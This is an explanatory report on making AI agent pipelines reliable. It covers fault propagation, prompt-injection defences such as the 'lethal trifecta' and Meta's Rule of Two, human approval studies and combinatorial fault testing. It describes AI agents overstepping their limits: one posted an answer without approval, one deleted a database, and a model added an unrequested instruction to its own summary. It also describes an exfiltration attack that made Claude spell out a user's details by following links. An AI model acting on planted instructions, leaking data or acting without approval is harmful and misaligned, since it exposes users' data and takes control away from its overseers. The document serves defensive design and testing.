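An agent has to wait or stop if it receives no message, but it can carry on if it receives only part of one. In one run, the agent responsible for checking a message accepted it even though three required pieces of evidence were missing. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was incomplete. The failure rate therefore includes some correct but unsupported answers.

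The most dangerous stage varied. In the website administration tasks, one model working in a simple chain of agents succeeded in 90.7 per cent of runs after losing a request for work, 72.2 per cent after losing an observation from the website, and none after losing the final handoff of evidence.

Rereading explains much of this difference. Across two team designs, the analysis covered 110 runs with a lost observation. In 82 of them, the agents later received another table from the website, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. By the final handoff, the agents had stopped consulting the website, so they could not replace the lost evidence. In three other groups of tasks, the agents never refetched missing information, and no run succeeded after losing a request or an observation.

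A team design with a second route for the evidence succeeded in 53.0 per cent of runs with faults, compared with about 3 per cent for the other designs. Changing the AI model rescued at most 4.5 per cent of failed runs. But the second route carried a copy of the same evidence, so it couldn't help if the evidence was wrong before the routes split.

### When multiplying success rates misleads

Multiplying the success rates of an agent's steps gives the chance of a run without mistakes, if each rate is for a step where all earlier steps were correct. Rates from short tests can make this estimate too high, because accuracy may fall as the context gets longer. The estimate also doesn't show how many mistakes to expect if the run isn't perfect.

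Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time until its first mistake, after which its success rate falls to 80 per cent for the rest of the run. The chance of a flawless run is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, with or without self-conditioning. But 100 runs will contain about 54 wrong steps on average, compared with 20 if the success rate stayed at 99 per cent. If every wrong step is a mistaken payment of the same size, the shop loses nearly three times as much.

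Multiplying success rates can also underestimate how many runs will be flawless. In this example, the success rate across all the steps is 97.3 per cent. Raising that to the 20th power predicts that 58 per cent of runs will be flawless, but the true figure is 82 per cent. The prediction is too low because the mistakes are concentrated in a few bad runs.

Recovery widens the gap between the calculated and actual numbers of completed tasks. Multiplication would count all 110 runs with a lost observation as failures, but 74 succeeded. No runs succeeded after a lost handoff, so the calculation would have been right for those. A designer should factor in recovery only where the agent will have another chance to read the facts.

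### Defences and what defeats them

| Defence | At the shop | Cost | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread facts before acting | The software fetches the order again just before the refund | Another lookup and a short delay | The source is wrong, or the same fault damages both readings |
| Record where facts came from | Each note gives its source, author and time | Longer notes, and rules for using the labels | A trusted source is wrong, or a summary drops the label |
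| Structured handoffs | Agents pass on the order number, amount and source in fixed fields | Someone has to design and maintain the fields | Every field is filled in, but one value is wrong |
| Checkpoints | The software saves the context after each verified stage, and returns to it after an error | The agent repeats the work done since then | The error was already there, or the agent has acted on it |
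| Fresh context for the checker | A reviewer sees the request and the original records, but not the agent's notes | The reviewer has to read the records again and may lack useful background | The reviewer gets the agent's summary instead, or the records are wrong |

**Rereading** works if the agent can still reach a good source. Zhou and colleagues tested a check that looked for the required evidence and fetched it again if something was wrong. Success rose from 55.6 to 100 per cent when part of the message was missing, and from 50 to 100 per cent when the evidence belonged to the wrong item. In a chain of agents where the fault also damaged the new evidence, none of 18 runs succeeded. Rereading only after a failed check used two fewer network requests per normal run than rereading every time, a saving of about 13 to 15 per cent. But a plausible wrong value can pass the check, so the shop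 should always reread the order before paying a refund.

Recording sources helps only if the agent uses the information. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents inherited notes about constraints that might no longer apply, and they could verify only one or two before acting. With one check, a rule about what to check raised the rate at which agents checked the entry that mattered from 0.3 to 43.7 per cent. With two checks, the same rule raised it from 10.0 to 99.7 per cent. Adding dates without a rule made a difference of only 2.3 percentage points.

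Labels also can't separate true from false information that arrives by the same route. *CAPTURE* (2026) used synthetic data to study planted memories and genuine changes in users' preferences. It found that knowing the origin was not enough to tell them apart when both came from the same source. At the shop, a customer's new address and a fraudster's false one could both come from the customer's email account.

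**Structured handoffs** make it easier for software to detect missing information. In Kim and colleagues' study, teams whose members checked each other's work reduced factual errors by 22.7 per cent on average, and by 31.4 per cent in financial analysis, where structured figures made checking easier. But fixed formats also introduce faults. Shah and colleagues found that mismatched data formats were the most common root cause in their sample, at 28.0 per cent.

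Restoring a **checkpoint** removes an error from the context, whereas adding a correction leaves the wrong and right versions side by side. If the software saves a checkpoint every ten steps and detects errors immediately, an agent repeats about five steps on average. But restoring the context doesn't reverse actions outside it. If the agent paid a refund after the checkpoint, the restored context won't include the payment, and the agent may pay it again. As after a crash, the software has to check what the agent has already done before the agent continues. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent memory, found that recoverability was one of the two least-studied properties. Most research concerned errors inside an agent's memory, which are easier to reverse than actions outside it.

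Giving the reviewer **a fresh context** keeps the agent's earlier mistakes out of it. This may matter more with capable models. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached almost complete agreement and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent.

A summary of the old context can bring errors into the new one. Willison describes a case in which an OpenAI model, during training, summarised its work on a coding task to free up space. It added an instruction to the summary that it did not answer to corporations or governments. OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour and observed such additions extremely rarely. A reviewer who relied on that summary would still have read an instruction that came from neither the user nor the developer.

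### Forbidding a dangerous combination

Planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, need a further defence because an attacker can keep rewriting them until they work. Willison, who coined the term, warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against giving one agent all three of these: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If the shop's agent had all three, a message could tell it to email other customers' addresses to a thief.

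In fault tree terms, the theft has a minimal cut set of four events: the agent has each of the three abilities, and the model obeys the planted instruction. Training and filters can make the model less likely to obey, but Willison argues that nobody can reliably prevent it. Removing any one of the abilities blocks this route even if the model obeys.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

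- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta gives the example of an assistant that manages a user's email. Text planted in a spam message could make the assistant forward private emails to an attacker. The designer can prevent this attack in three ways.

| Property removed | How | What the user gives up |
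|---|---|---|
| A | The assistant reads only emails from trusted senders | Help with messages from strangers |
| B | The assistant runs in a test environment without private data | Help with the real inbox |
| C | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | Quick replies to everyone else |

An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires supervision by a person or another reliable check.

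Meta borrowed the form of the rule from the Chromium browser project, which tells programmers to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, *Chromium Docs*, 2025). In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's version because it covers changes of state, such as an unjustified refund obtained through a planted instruction, while his own rule covers only data theft.

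### Criticisms of the two rules

An agent with only two of Meta's properties can still do harm. A shop's agent with no access to private data might read customers' messages (A) and issue discount codes (C), so a planted instruction could make it issue thousands. The PocketOS agent had access to a sensitive system (B) and could change it (C). It deleted the database without any planted text, as far as published accounts show. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. Those belong to other cut sets, which need other safeguards.

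Memory can also defeat a rule that applies to one session at a time. Suppose an agent reads a planted instruction on Monday and saves it in its notes. On Tuesday, a new session opens the notes and has access to customer data and email. The designer might count only B (private data) and C (external communication), but the notes also expose the agent to A (untrusted input). Meta doesn't say whether saving a note counts as changing state. Labelling the note as untrusted would reveal the problem if the software kept the label between sessions.

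It can also be hard to tell whether an ability is really gone. Anthropic restricted which web addresses Claude could open, so that an attacker couldn't make it put private data into an address. But Claude could still follow links on pages it had already opened. In an attack that Willison described in July 2026, Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following such links.

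Newer models resist planted instructions much better, so the rules might now seem too strict. In a test commissioned by Anthropic in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with an automatic safety check. In a public challenge, about 6,000 emailed attempts failed to extract a secret from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6.

Yet a defence that stops known attacks may fail against new ones. Willison reports that researchers in 2025 tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each, and most failed more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original tests of most of the 12 had found almost no successful attacks. Even if the 720 attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as one in 240 at 95 per cent confidence. A shop might accept that risk for discount codes worth a few pounds, but not for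 its customer database.

Many useful agents need all three properties, and Meta admits that some will be hard to fit into its rule. For example, a background process loses much of its value if it has to keep stopping for approval. Approval can also fail, and Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning.

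## Making the human operator a working safeguard

Designers often put a person at the point where an agent's action could do serious harm. That person is a safeguard only if they can notice a problem and stop it. Aviation has a procedure for checking this.

When the safety of an aircraft depends on the crew dealing with a failure, the FAA expects the maker to verify that the system will give a warning whatever the cause of the failure and the phase of flight, that the crew will recognise it, and that they will have a reasonable chance of completing the right action in time. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists help make these judgements, and in complex cases the maker may need to confirm them in a simulator or in flight. The maker also has to consider what would happen if the crew did the wrong thing or nothing. If the crew might not cope, the maker must change the task or the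 system.

While checking the crew's part, the maker may assume that the warning system works, because the FAA deals with lost warnings separately. These checks don't mention authority, presumably because a captain already has it. An employee who supervises an agent may have neither a working warning nor the authority to act, so a designer should ask five questions:

- Information: does anything tell the operator that there is a problem?
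- Source: does the information come from somewhere that the same fault has not affected?
- Time: can the operator understand the problem and act before the harm is done?
- Skill: do they know what the information means and what to do about it?
- Authority: may they stop the action, and will the system obey them?

Whether a human operator can catch an error depends on the fault. The shop's refund operator would probably catch a £400 refund for a £40 kettle, because both figures are on the screen. They can't catch a duplicate refund using only the agent's day-old record. They could check the payment provider's records, but someone who approves 600 refunds in an eight-hour day has only 48 seconds for each.

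### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power cut hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). The power cut began in northern Ohio, where the company FirstEnergy ran the grid. A regional body, MISO, watched over FirstEnergy's grid and others. The task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, gives the order of events.

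| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator, which calculates the condition of the grid from measurements, gives an unusable result because its model includes a line that is out of service |
| About 13:07 | An analyst corrects the model but forgets to switch the automatic runs back on, then goes to lunch |
| 13:31 | A large generator near Cleveland shuts down |
| 14:02 | A line in southern Ohio fails, and nothing updates MISO's model |
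| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls without any warning |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm software fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | The first of three major FirstEnergy lines touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:32 | The second line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41 | The third line does the same |
| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator tells the company's computer staff that the screens are not updating |
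| 16:04 | MISO's state estimator is fully working again |
| 16:06 | A fourth major line disconnects, and failures spread across the region |

Until 15:05, FirstEnergy's grid could still have survived the loss of any one element. After the first line failed, the company had 30 minutes under industry rules to make the grid secure again. Its operators didn't know the line had failed, and a second line failed before the 30 minutes had passed.

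The operators did not know the alarm system had failed because it had no alarm for its own failure. Paper charts on the control room wall kept scrolling, but the pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement. The failed servers automatically paged the computer staff, who did not tell the control room. The staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the operators that the alarms were working.

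Better information reached the control room by telephone. A neighbouring company, AEP, rang at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a line that had briefly disconnected. The operators replied that they had seen no alarm and therefore no problem. A nuclear plant rang three times from about 15:35, twice to report voltage spikes and then, at 15:46, to warn that its generating unit was close to shutting down. The callers' information did not depend on FirstEnergy's alarms, but the operators judged it against their own outdated screens.

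FirstEnergy's operators also had too little time, skill and authority. They had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training for one. Industry policy let them cut off some customers to protect the rest, but the company had few switches it could open remotely to do this. The task force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, could have prevented the wider blackout if done before the fourth line failed. The task force also warned that by 15:46 it may have been too late.

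The grid was supposed to have four safeguards: the alarms, the backup server, FirstEnergy's operators and MISO. The first three depended on the same software. The backup failed because it took over the alarm program in its stalled state, and the operators assumed that no alarms meant no problems. MISO's tool was out of action for unrelated reasons. Even working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. The task force also blamed untrimmed trees and FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, and the company didn't routinely work out which further failures its grid could withstand.

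### What a second reviewer adds

A common response to a missed error is to add another reviewer. Nuclear engineers use the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method from a 1983 handbook, to estimate how much this helps. An analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence between two human actions, based on how related the tasks are and how close they are in place and time.

Suppose the second reviewer, working alone, misses a share k of errors. If the first reviewer has missed an error, the chance that the second also misses it is a + (1 − a)k, where a is a weight between 0 and 1. The table sets k to 1 in 100, and its last column assumes that the first reviewer also misses 1 in 100 errors.

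| Dependence | a | Formula | Second misses what the first missed | Both miss the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | k | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k)/20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k)/7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k)/2 | 50% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Even low dependence between two reviewers makes a joint miss six times as likely as it would be if they were independent. Choosing a more careful second reviewer does little to reduce that dependent risk. At moderate dependence, someone who misses only 1 error in 1,000 when working alone would still miss 14 per cent of what the first reviewer missed, compared with 15 per cent for the original second reviewer. Lowering the dependence would be better, for example by giving the second reviewer the payment provider's records and hiding the first reviewer's decision.

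*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the handbook gave no documented basis for the weights in its formulas and recommended revising them when data became available. Engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades.

Yang and Park estimated the weights from the mistakes of student operators on a nuclear simulator. In eight pairs of actions, the weight a ranged from 0.2 to 1, far above the handbook's "low" and "moderate" values. But each estimate relied on one or two students who got both actions wrong, and every published pair had at least one such student, which favours high figures. The study also covered successive actions in one operating scenario, not one person checking another's work. The formulas can therefore show a designer how quickly dependence reduces the value of a second reviewer, but the figures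 of 6 and 15 per cent aren't measurements.

### How people approve agents' requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93 per cent of these prompts, according to an early Anthropic figure reported in the Resilient Cyber newsletter's *the human in the loop illusion*. By August 2026 they approved 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude instead presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans.

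A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of all requests. To find out what reviewers miss, someone has to know which requests are dangerous.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier that judges each action blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

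The published counts also show that the classifier let through 116 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of those, when about 16 would be expected if the two safeguards' misses were independent. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. THERP's weight a would be about 0.6, which is above the value for "high" dependence, although six cases are too few for a precise figure.

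Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product. The testers were also not working on their own code, and people may be more careful with their own files. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes most controlled studies of oversight for using artificial checking tasks.

In other experiments, people also missed faults that had no obvious signs. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the defects that made the checks fail. They often felt highly confident but missed the defects that passed, because they ran generic checks or misread the evidence. In earlier interviews, one user said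 they looked closely at an agent's work only when it failed.

People do better at some kinds of request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The paper reports that people who had to approve or reject each action blocked about 60 per cent of the overreach, while an automated reviewer blocked about 54 per cent. The classifier may be better at recognising destructive commands, while users know more about what they wanted, which would explain the contrast with Anthropic's result. The two studies also differed in their participants, tasks and reviewing software.

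### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the underlying difficulty an irony of automation. As Dissanayake and colleagues summarise her argument, automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the experience they need when the automation fails. FirstEnergy's operators had years of experience with routine operation but no practice in handling what happened on 14 August. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues similarly complained of coding skills "getting rusty" because AI generated everything.

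A more reliable agent makes this worse. If the refund agent is wrong once in 200 requests, an operator who sees 600 requests a day encounters three mistakes a day. If it is wrong once in 20,000, the operator encounters one about every 33 days, and by then has little reason to expect it.

The better agent is still the safer choice. Even if the operator catches none of its mistakes, only one request in 20,000 goes wrong, compared with one in 1,000 when the operator catches 80 per cent of the first agent's mistakes. The danger is assuming that the operator still catches 80 per cent and relaxing other safeguards because of that.

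### The Meta incident

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, as The Information first reported. An engineer followed the answer, which was wrong, and for about two hours company and user data was open to engineers who had no permission to see it. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its scale, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. The company said nobody had mishandled user data.

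A Meta spokesperson told The Verge, in remarks quoted on Slashdot, that the agent had only answered a question. The spokesperson said that the person dealing with the agent knew it was a bot, and that the exposure would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks".

That is probably true, but it assumes the engineer could have been a safeguard. People who ask a technical question usually don't know the answer, so they have trouble spotting a wrong one. A label saying that the author is a bot warns them to be careful but doesn't show them what is wrong. The engineer had enough access to make the change, and the published accounts don't mention anyone else who had to confirm it. Two people could have caught the mistake, but the agent bypassed one by posting without approval, and the other, the engineer, had to rely on the agent's advice.

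### Better ways to involve a person

Designers can have the agent ask for approval less often and save prompts for actions that are hard to undo. One way is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 per cent. At that rate, a session would take about six times as many actions to reach 50 prompts, the point after which Anthropic's testers did worst.

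Yan's experiment suggests that asking less often has limited benefit. One group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet blocked only about 40 per cent of the overreach. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent requested. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Asking less often may still help in long sessions, since Yan's simulated day was short. But if an action should never be allowed, blocking it automatically is safer than asking about it, even rarely.

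**Showing evidence beside the request** addresses another weakness, uninformative prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Of those, 80 involved users who had let the software approve actions automatically, and 31 involved uninformative prompts. For example, a prompt to run a short set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action.

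More information doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't change meaningfully. A shop might do better to show evidence from outside the agent, and to have software compare the records first. A message such as "The payment provider shows a £40 refund yesterday" makes a silent fault visible, and people are much better at catching visible faults.

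A delay, like the 48 hours that Railway introduced after PocketOS's nine-second deletion, can replace an approval prompt. The agent carries on working, and staff can cancel the action once they see a problem, instead of having to predict the problem from a line of code. However, somebody still has to notice the mistake in time, and actions that can't wait, such as an urgent payment or a reply to a waiting customer, need another safeguard. The case for delays rests mainly on this reasoning, so a shop should measure how many mistakes its staff cancel in time.

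Practice with planted errors would give operators some of the experience that automation takes away. The shop could slip a few false refund requests into the queue each week, with software that blocks the payment if someone approves one. Operators would see mistakes more often, and the shop would learn their catch rate. If they caught 40 out of 50, the true rate would probably lie between about 67 and 89 per cent. Operators may learn to spot only the planted requests, or dismiss a real error as another test. Basing the examples on past mistakes and changing them often would reduce this problem. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted commands can measure attention, but each tester saw only one, so it doesn't show that practice improves attention.

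Automated approval removes most of the operator's burden of approving actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents it as an answer to approval fatigue, and in August 2026 the company began making auto mode the default for several account types. A classifier lets safe actions proceed and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In one case inside Anthropic, after Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, the classifier stopped it from publishing the report on a public site instead.

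The classifier still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, and it may share blind spots with the agent it checks. Its advantage over manual approval in real use is also uncertain. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automated approval. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

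Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Similarly, an engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses automated approval for all his own coding. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, however, he turns automated approval off and reads each review before it goes out.

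## Testing several faults together and keeping safeguards working

A tester who tried each fault in the double refund separately would pass the design both times, because the shop loses money only when the old record and the disabled duplicate check occur in the same run.

The same thing can happen inside a single program. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), show a defect in code that runs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. A test that meets only one of these conditions passes. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describes a real medical device failure that occurred when the altitude setting was 0 metres and the flow rate was below 2.2 litres a minute.

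### How many conditions a failure needs

The refund pipeline can have at least twelve kinds of fault. Six affect tools: timeouts, refusals, malformed replies, and stale, partial or wrong data. Four affect the context: missing, contradictory, truncated and planted text. The other two are a disabled duplicate check and an operator who approves everything. Twelve kinds of fault form 66 pairs and 220 triples, so testing the triples as well as the pairs would more than quadruple the work. It therefore helps to know how often a failure occurs only when three conditions are present together.

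Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a NASA system that stores and analyses scientific data. A single condition was enough to trigger 67 per cent of the failures, two or fewer triggered 93 per cent, and three or fewer triggered 98 per cent. They also reviewed earlier studies of other software. Testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97 per cent of the flaws behind 109 medical device recalls, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, no failure needed more than six conditions. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, nobody has since found a failure that needs more than six.

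These results support testing pairs first, but pairs are not always enough. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that testing pairs would have found between 50 and 97 per cent of faults, depending on the study. The counts also include only failures that somebody noticed and could explain. Only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices contained enough information to explain the failure, and failures caused by rare combinations may be the hardest to explain.

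A "condition" in these studies is usually an input or a setting, and the conditions expose one defect in the program. Two broken safeguards are a different kind of combination, so pair tests may not find 93 per cent of an agent's failures. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the approach may work less well for software that depends on the order of events, as an agent does.

Software testers save time by covering many combinations of settings in each test, using a table called a covering array. In an example from LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, 13 tests cover every on/off combination for any three of ten settings, while testing every combination of all ten would take 1,024 tests.

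Covering arrays work less well for faults. Seven runs could cover every pair of the twelve faults, but in one such design, six of the runs average eight faults each. A refused password would end many of those runs before a stale record could have any effect, and after a bad result the tester wouldn't know which faults were responsible. It is better to inject one or two faults at a time and to use a covering array for ordinary conditions, such as the order's price, the payment method and the length of the customer's message.

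### Faults in the code that handles faults

Code that responds to errors is a good place to look for a second fault, because it runs only after something else has gone wrong. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Ding Yuan and colleagues studied 198 user-reported failures in five systems for storing and processing data across many servers. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost service or data. In 92 per cent of these, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly.

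Simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58 per cent of the catastrophic cases. Some of this code was empty or contained only a programmer's note to write it later. Across all 198 failures, 77 per cent needed more than one event to trigger them, and the order of events usually mattered. But 90 per cent needed no more than three events, so testers could reproduce most of them with short sequences.

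Those systems were not AI agents, but an agent pipeline also has code for retries, timeouts and handoffs. A tester at the shop could make the payment service time out and then make the stored idempotency key unavailable, so that the retry code meets a second fault while handling the first. The safe response would be to leave the refund unpaid and tell staff, because a retry with a new key could pay it twice.

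### Working backwards from a good outcome

A tester who picks combinations by hand may miss any that are hard to imagine. Lineage-driven fault injection, which Peter Alvaro, Joshua Rosen and Joseph Hellerstein introduced in 2015, derives them from a run that went well. As Zhou and colleagues summarise it, the method targets the dependencies whose disruption is most likely to invalidate an outcome. The tester:

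1. runs the system without faults and records everything that the good outcome depended on, which is its lineage
2. finds a small set of faults that would break every known route to that outcome
3. injects those faults and runs the system again
4. looks at the result. If the outcome is still good, some other route produced it, so the tester adds that route to the lineage and returns to step 2. If the outcome is bad, the tester has found a combination that the design cannot survive.

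The search ends when no untested set remains within an agreed size.

Suppose a customer has already received a refund for a kettle by phoning a colleague at the shop, and also writes in about it. By the next evening, the customer should have been refunded £40 in total, not £80.

| Run | Faults injected | What happens | Route that protects the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The agent sees the earlier refund and requests nothing | Up-to-date record |
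| 2 | Old record | The payment service rejects the second refund | Duplicate check |
| 3 | Old record, duplicate check off | The shop pays twice, and staff recover £40 the next day | Nightly comparison of accounts |
| 4 | Old record, duplicate check off, comparison not running | The customer keeps £80 | None |

Four runs are enough to find a dangerous triple. One of its faults, the missing comparison, was not even on the list of twelve.

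The fault sets in step 2 resemble the minimal cut sets of a fault tree and, like them, can mislead if two routes share a cause the tester has not traced. An AI model may also take a different route on a repeat run, so one good result does not prove a safeguard will work every time.

### A test plan for the refund agent

The plan below uses a copy of the shop's systems, with invented customers and no real money. The tester first tests each of the twelve faults alone, then prioritizes five pairs in which the second fault weakens the protection against the first.

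| Pair of faults | Expected safe behaviour |
|---|---|
| The order record is old, and the duplicate check is off | The software detects that the check is off and holds the refund in a queue |
| The payment service pays but its reply gets lost, and its records are an hour behind | Any retry uses the original key, so the customer gets £40 once |
| One source gives a wrong balance, and the second source does not answer | The agent pays nothing and tells staff that it could not confirm the balance |
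| The refund policy is missing its list of exceptions, and the operator approves everything | The software detects the missing text and stops before asking for approval |
| A message contains an instruction to refund £4,000, and the operator approves everything | The payment service refuses any refund above the order's price |

For each run, the tester measures:

- whether both faults really occurred
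- how much money went to the wrong place, according to the payment provider's test records
- whether anything alerted staff, and how soon
- whether the agent's final report matched what had happened.

Without the first measurement, the tester might count a run as safe only because it ended before the fault was due. Zhou and colleagues excluded such runs from their counts. The tester also needs runs without faults to find out how many valid refunds the safeguards block.

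The rarer the harmful response the shop wants to find, the more runs it needs. If a pair of faults causes no harm in 59 runs, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it causes harm less than about 5 per cent of the time, provided that the runs are independent and typical. Five runs have a 97 per cent chance of exposing a pair that causes harm half the time, but only a 23 per cent chance of exposing one that causes harm 5 per cent of the time.

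| Stage | Runs |
|---|---|
| No faults | 100 |
| 12 single faults, 20 runs each | 240 |
| 5 priority pairs, 59 runs each | 295 |
| 61 other pairs, 5 runs each | 305 |
| Total | 940 |

Running each individual fault, pair and triple 59 times would take 17,582 runs. In this plan, the tester tries a triple only if working backwards from a good outcome leads to it.

If any request reaches a live system, the tester ends the whole test immediately. After a wrongful payment, the tester stops testing that pair of faults until someone has fixed the design, then restarts the pair's count of harmless runs and repeats the single-fault tests for every part that changed. Testing is complete when all five priority pairs have reached 59 harmless runs in a row and the other stages have produced no wrongful payments.

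A limit of 5 per cent can be strict enough because it applies only to runs that contain both faults. If an old record and a broken duplicate check occur together in one request in 100,000, the shop would pay twice in fewer than one request in 2 million. If the faults shared a cause, they would occur together more often, and the shop would need a stricter limit.

### What agent tests have combined

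Most of the main agent tests inject one fault per run. Mazumder and Lia changed one tool reply in each scenario. Zhou and colleagues, who did more than 29,000 runs in total, chose one fault and one injection point for each faulty run. Li came closer to testing a pair of faults, and found that agents duplicated far more actions when a lost reply coincided with out-of-date records. Engineers have had tools for exploring combinations of faults in ordinary distributed software for years.

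*POIROT* deliberately combines faults. One of its tests uses a simulated clinic that plans robot-assisted walking therapy for children with cerebral palsy. Three AI agents play a doctor, a head of rehabilitation and a physiotherapist. The researchers planted five faults: one in each agent, one in the robot's sensor data, and a parent who pressed for too many sessions. They tested each fault alone, nine of the ten possible pairs, and all five together, with ten trials of each. The agents then had to identify exactly which parts were at fault.

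| Method, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Correct with one fault | Correct with several faults |
|---|---|---|
| One outside AI reviewer | 32% | 10% |
| Agents share their assessments and question each other, then vote | 68% | 29% |
| Agents assess themselves and vote independently | 86% | 52% |

The single-fault results were a poor predictor of the results for pairs. When the agents voted independently, they identified the physiotherapist's fault and the sensor fault in all ten trials when each occurred alone, but they never identified the two together. They identified the doctor's fault in only three of ten trials when it occurred alone, but identified the doctor's and sensor faults together in eight of ten.

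Finding only one of two faults counted as wrong, which partly explains the lower scores for combinations. But the vote count used the true number of faults, which an investigator wouldn't know after a real accident. The test measures whether agents can assign blame after a run, not whether they avoid harm during it, so it shows that combined faults can be much harder to diagnose but not which combinations are most dangerous.

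Diagnosis is difficult even with one fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentChaosBench, a set of 250 faulty runs and 25 normal ones from five applications. Each faulty run contains one of ten kinds of fault, which an AI model has to identify from a record of the run. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, gave the right fault as its first answer in 24.8 per cent of cases, compared with about 9 per cent for random guessing. It named both the fault and its location in 22 per cent of the cases that had a location.

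The results varied greatly between faults. DeepSeek-v4-pro's top three answers included the right one for 24 of 25 failed tools but for only one of 25 bypassed guardrails, where a safety check recorded a pass for a request it should have blocked. Giving models a normal run of the same task for comparison didn't help, because a working check also records a pass when nothing is wrong.

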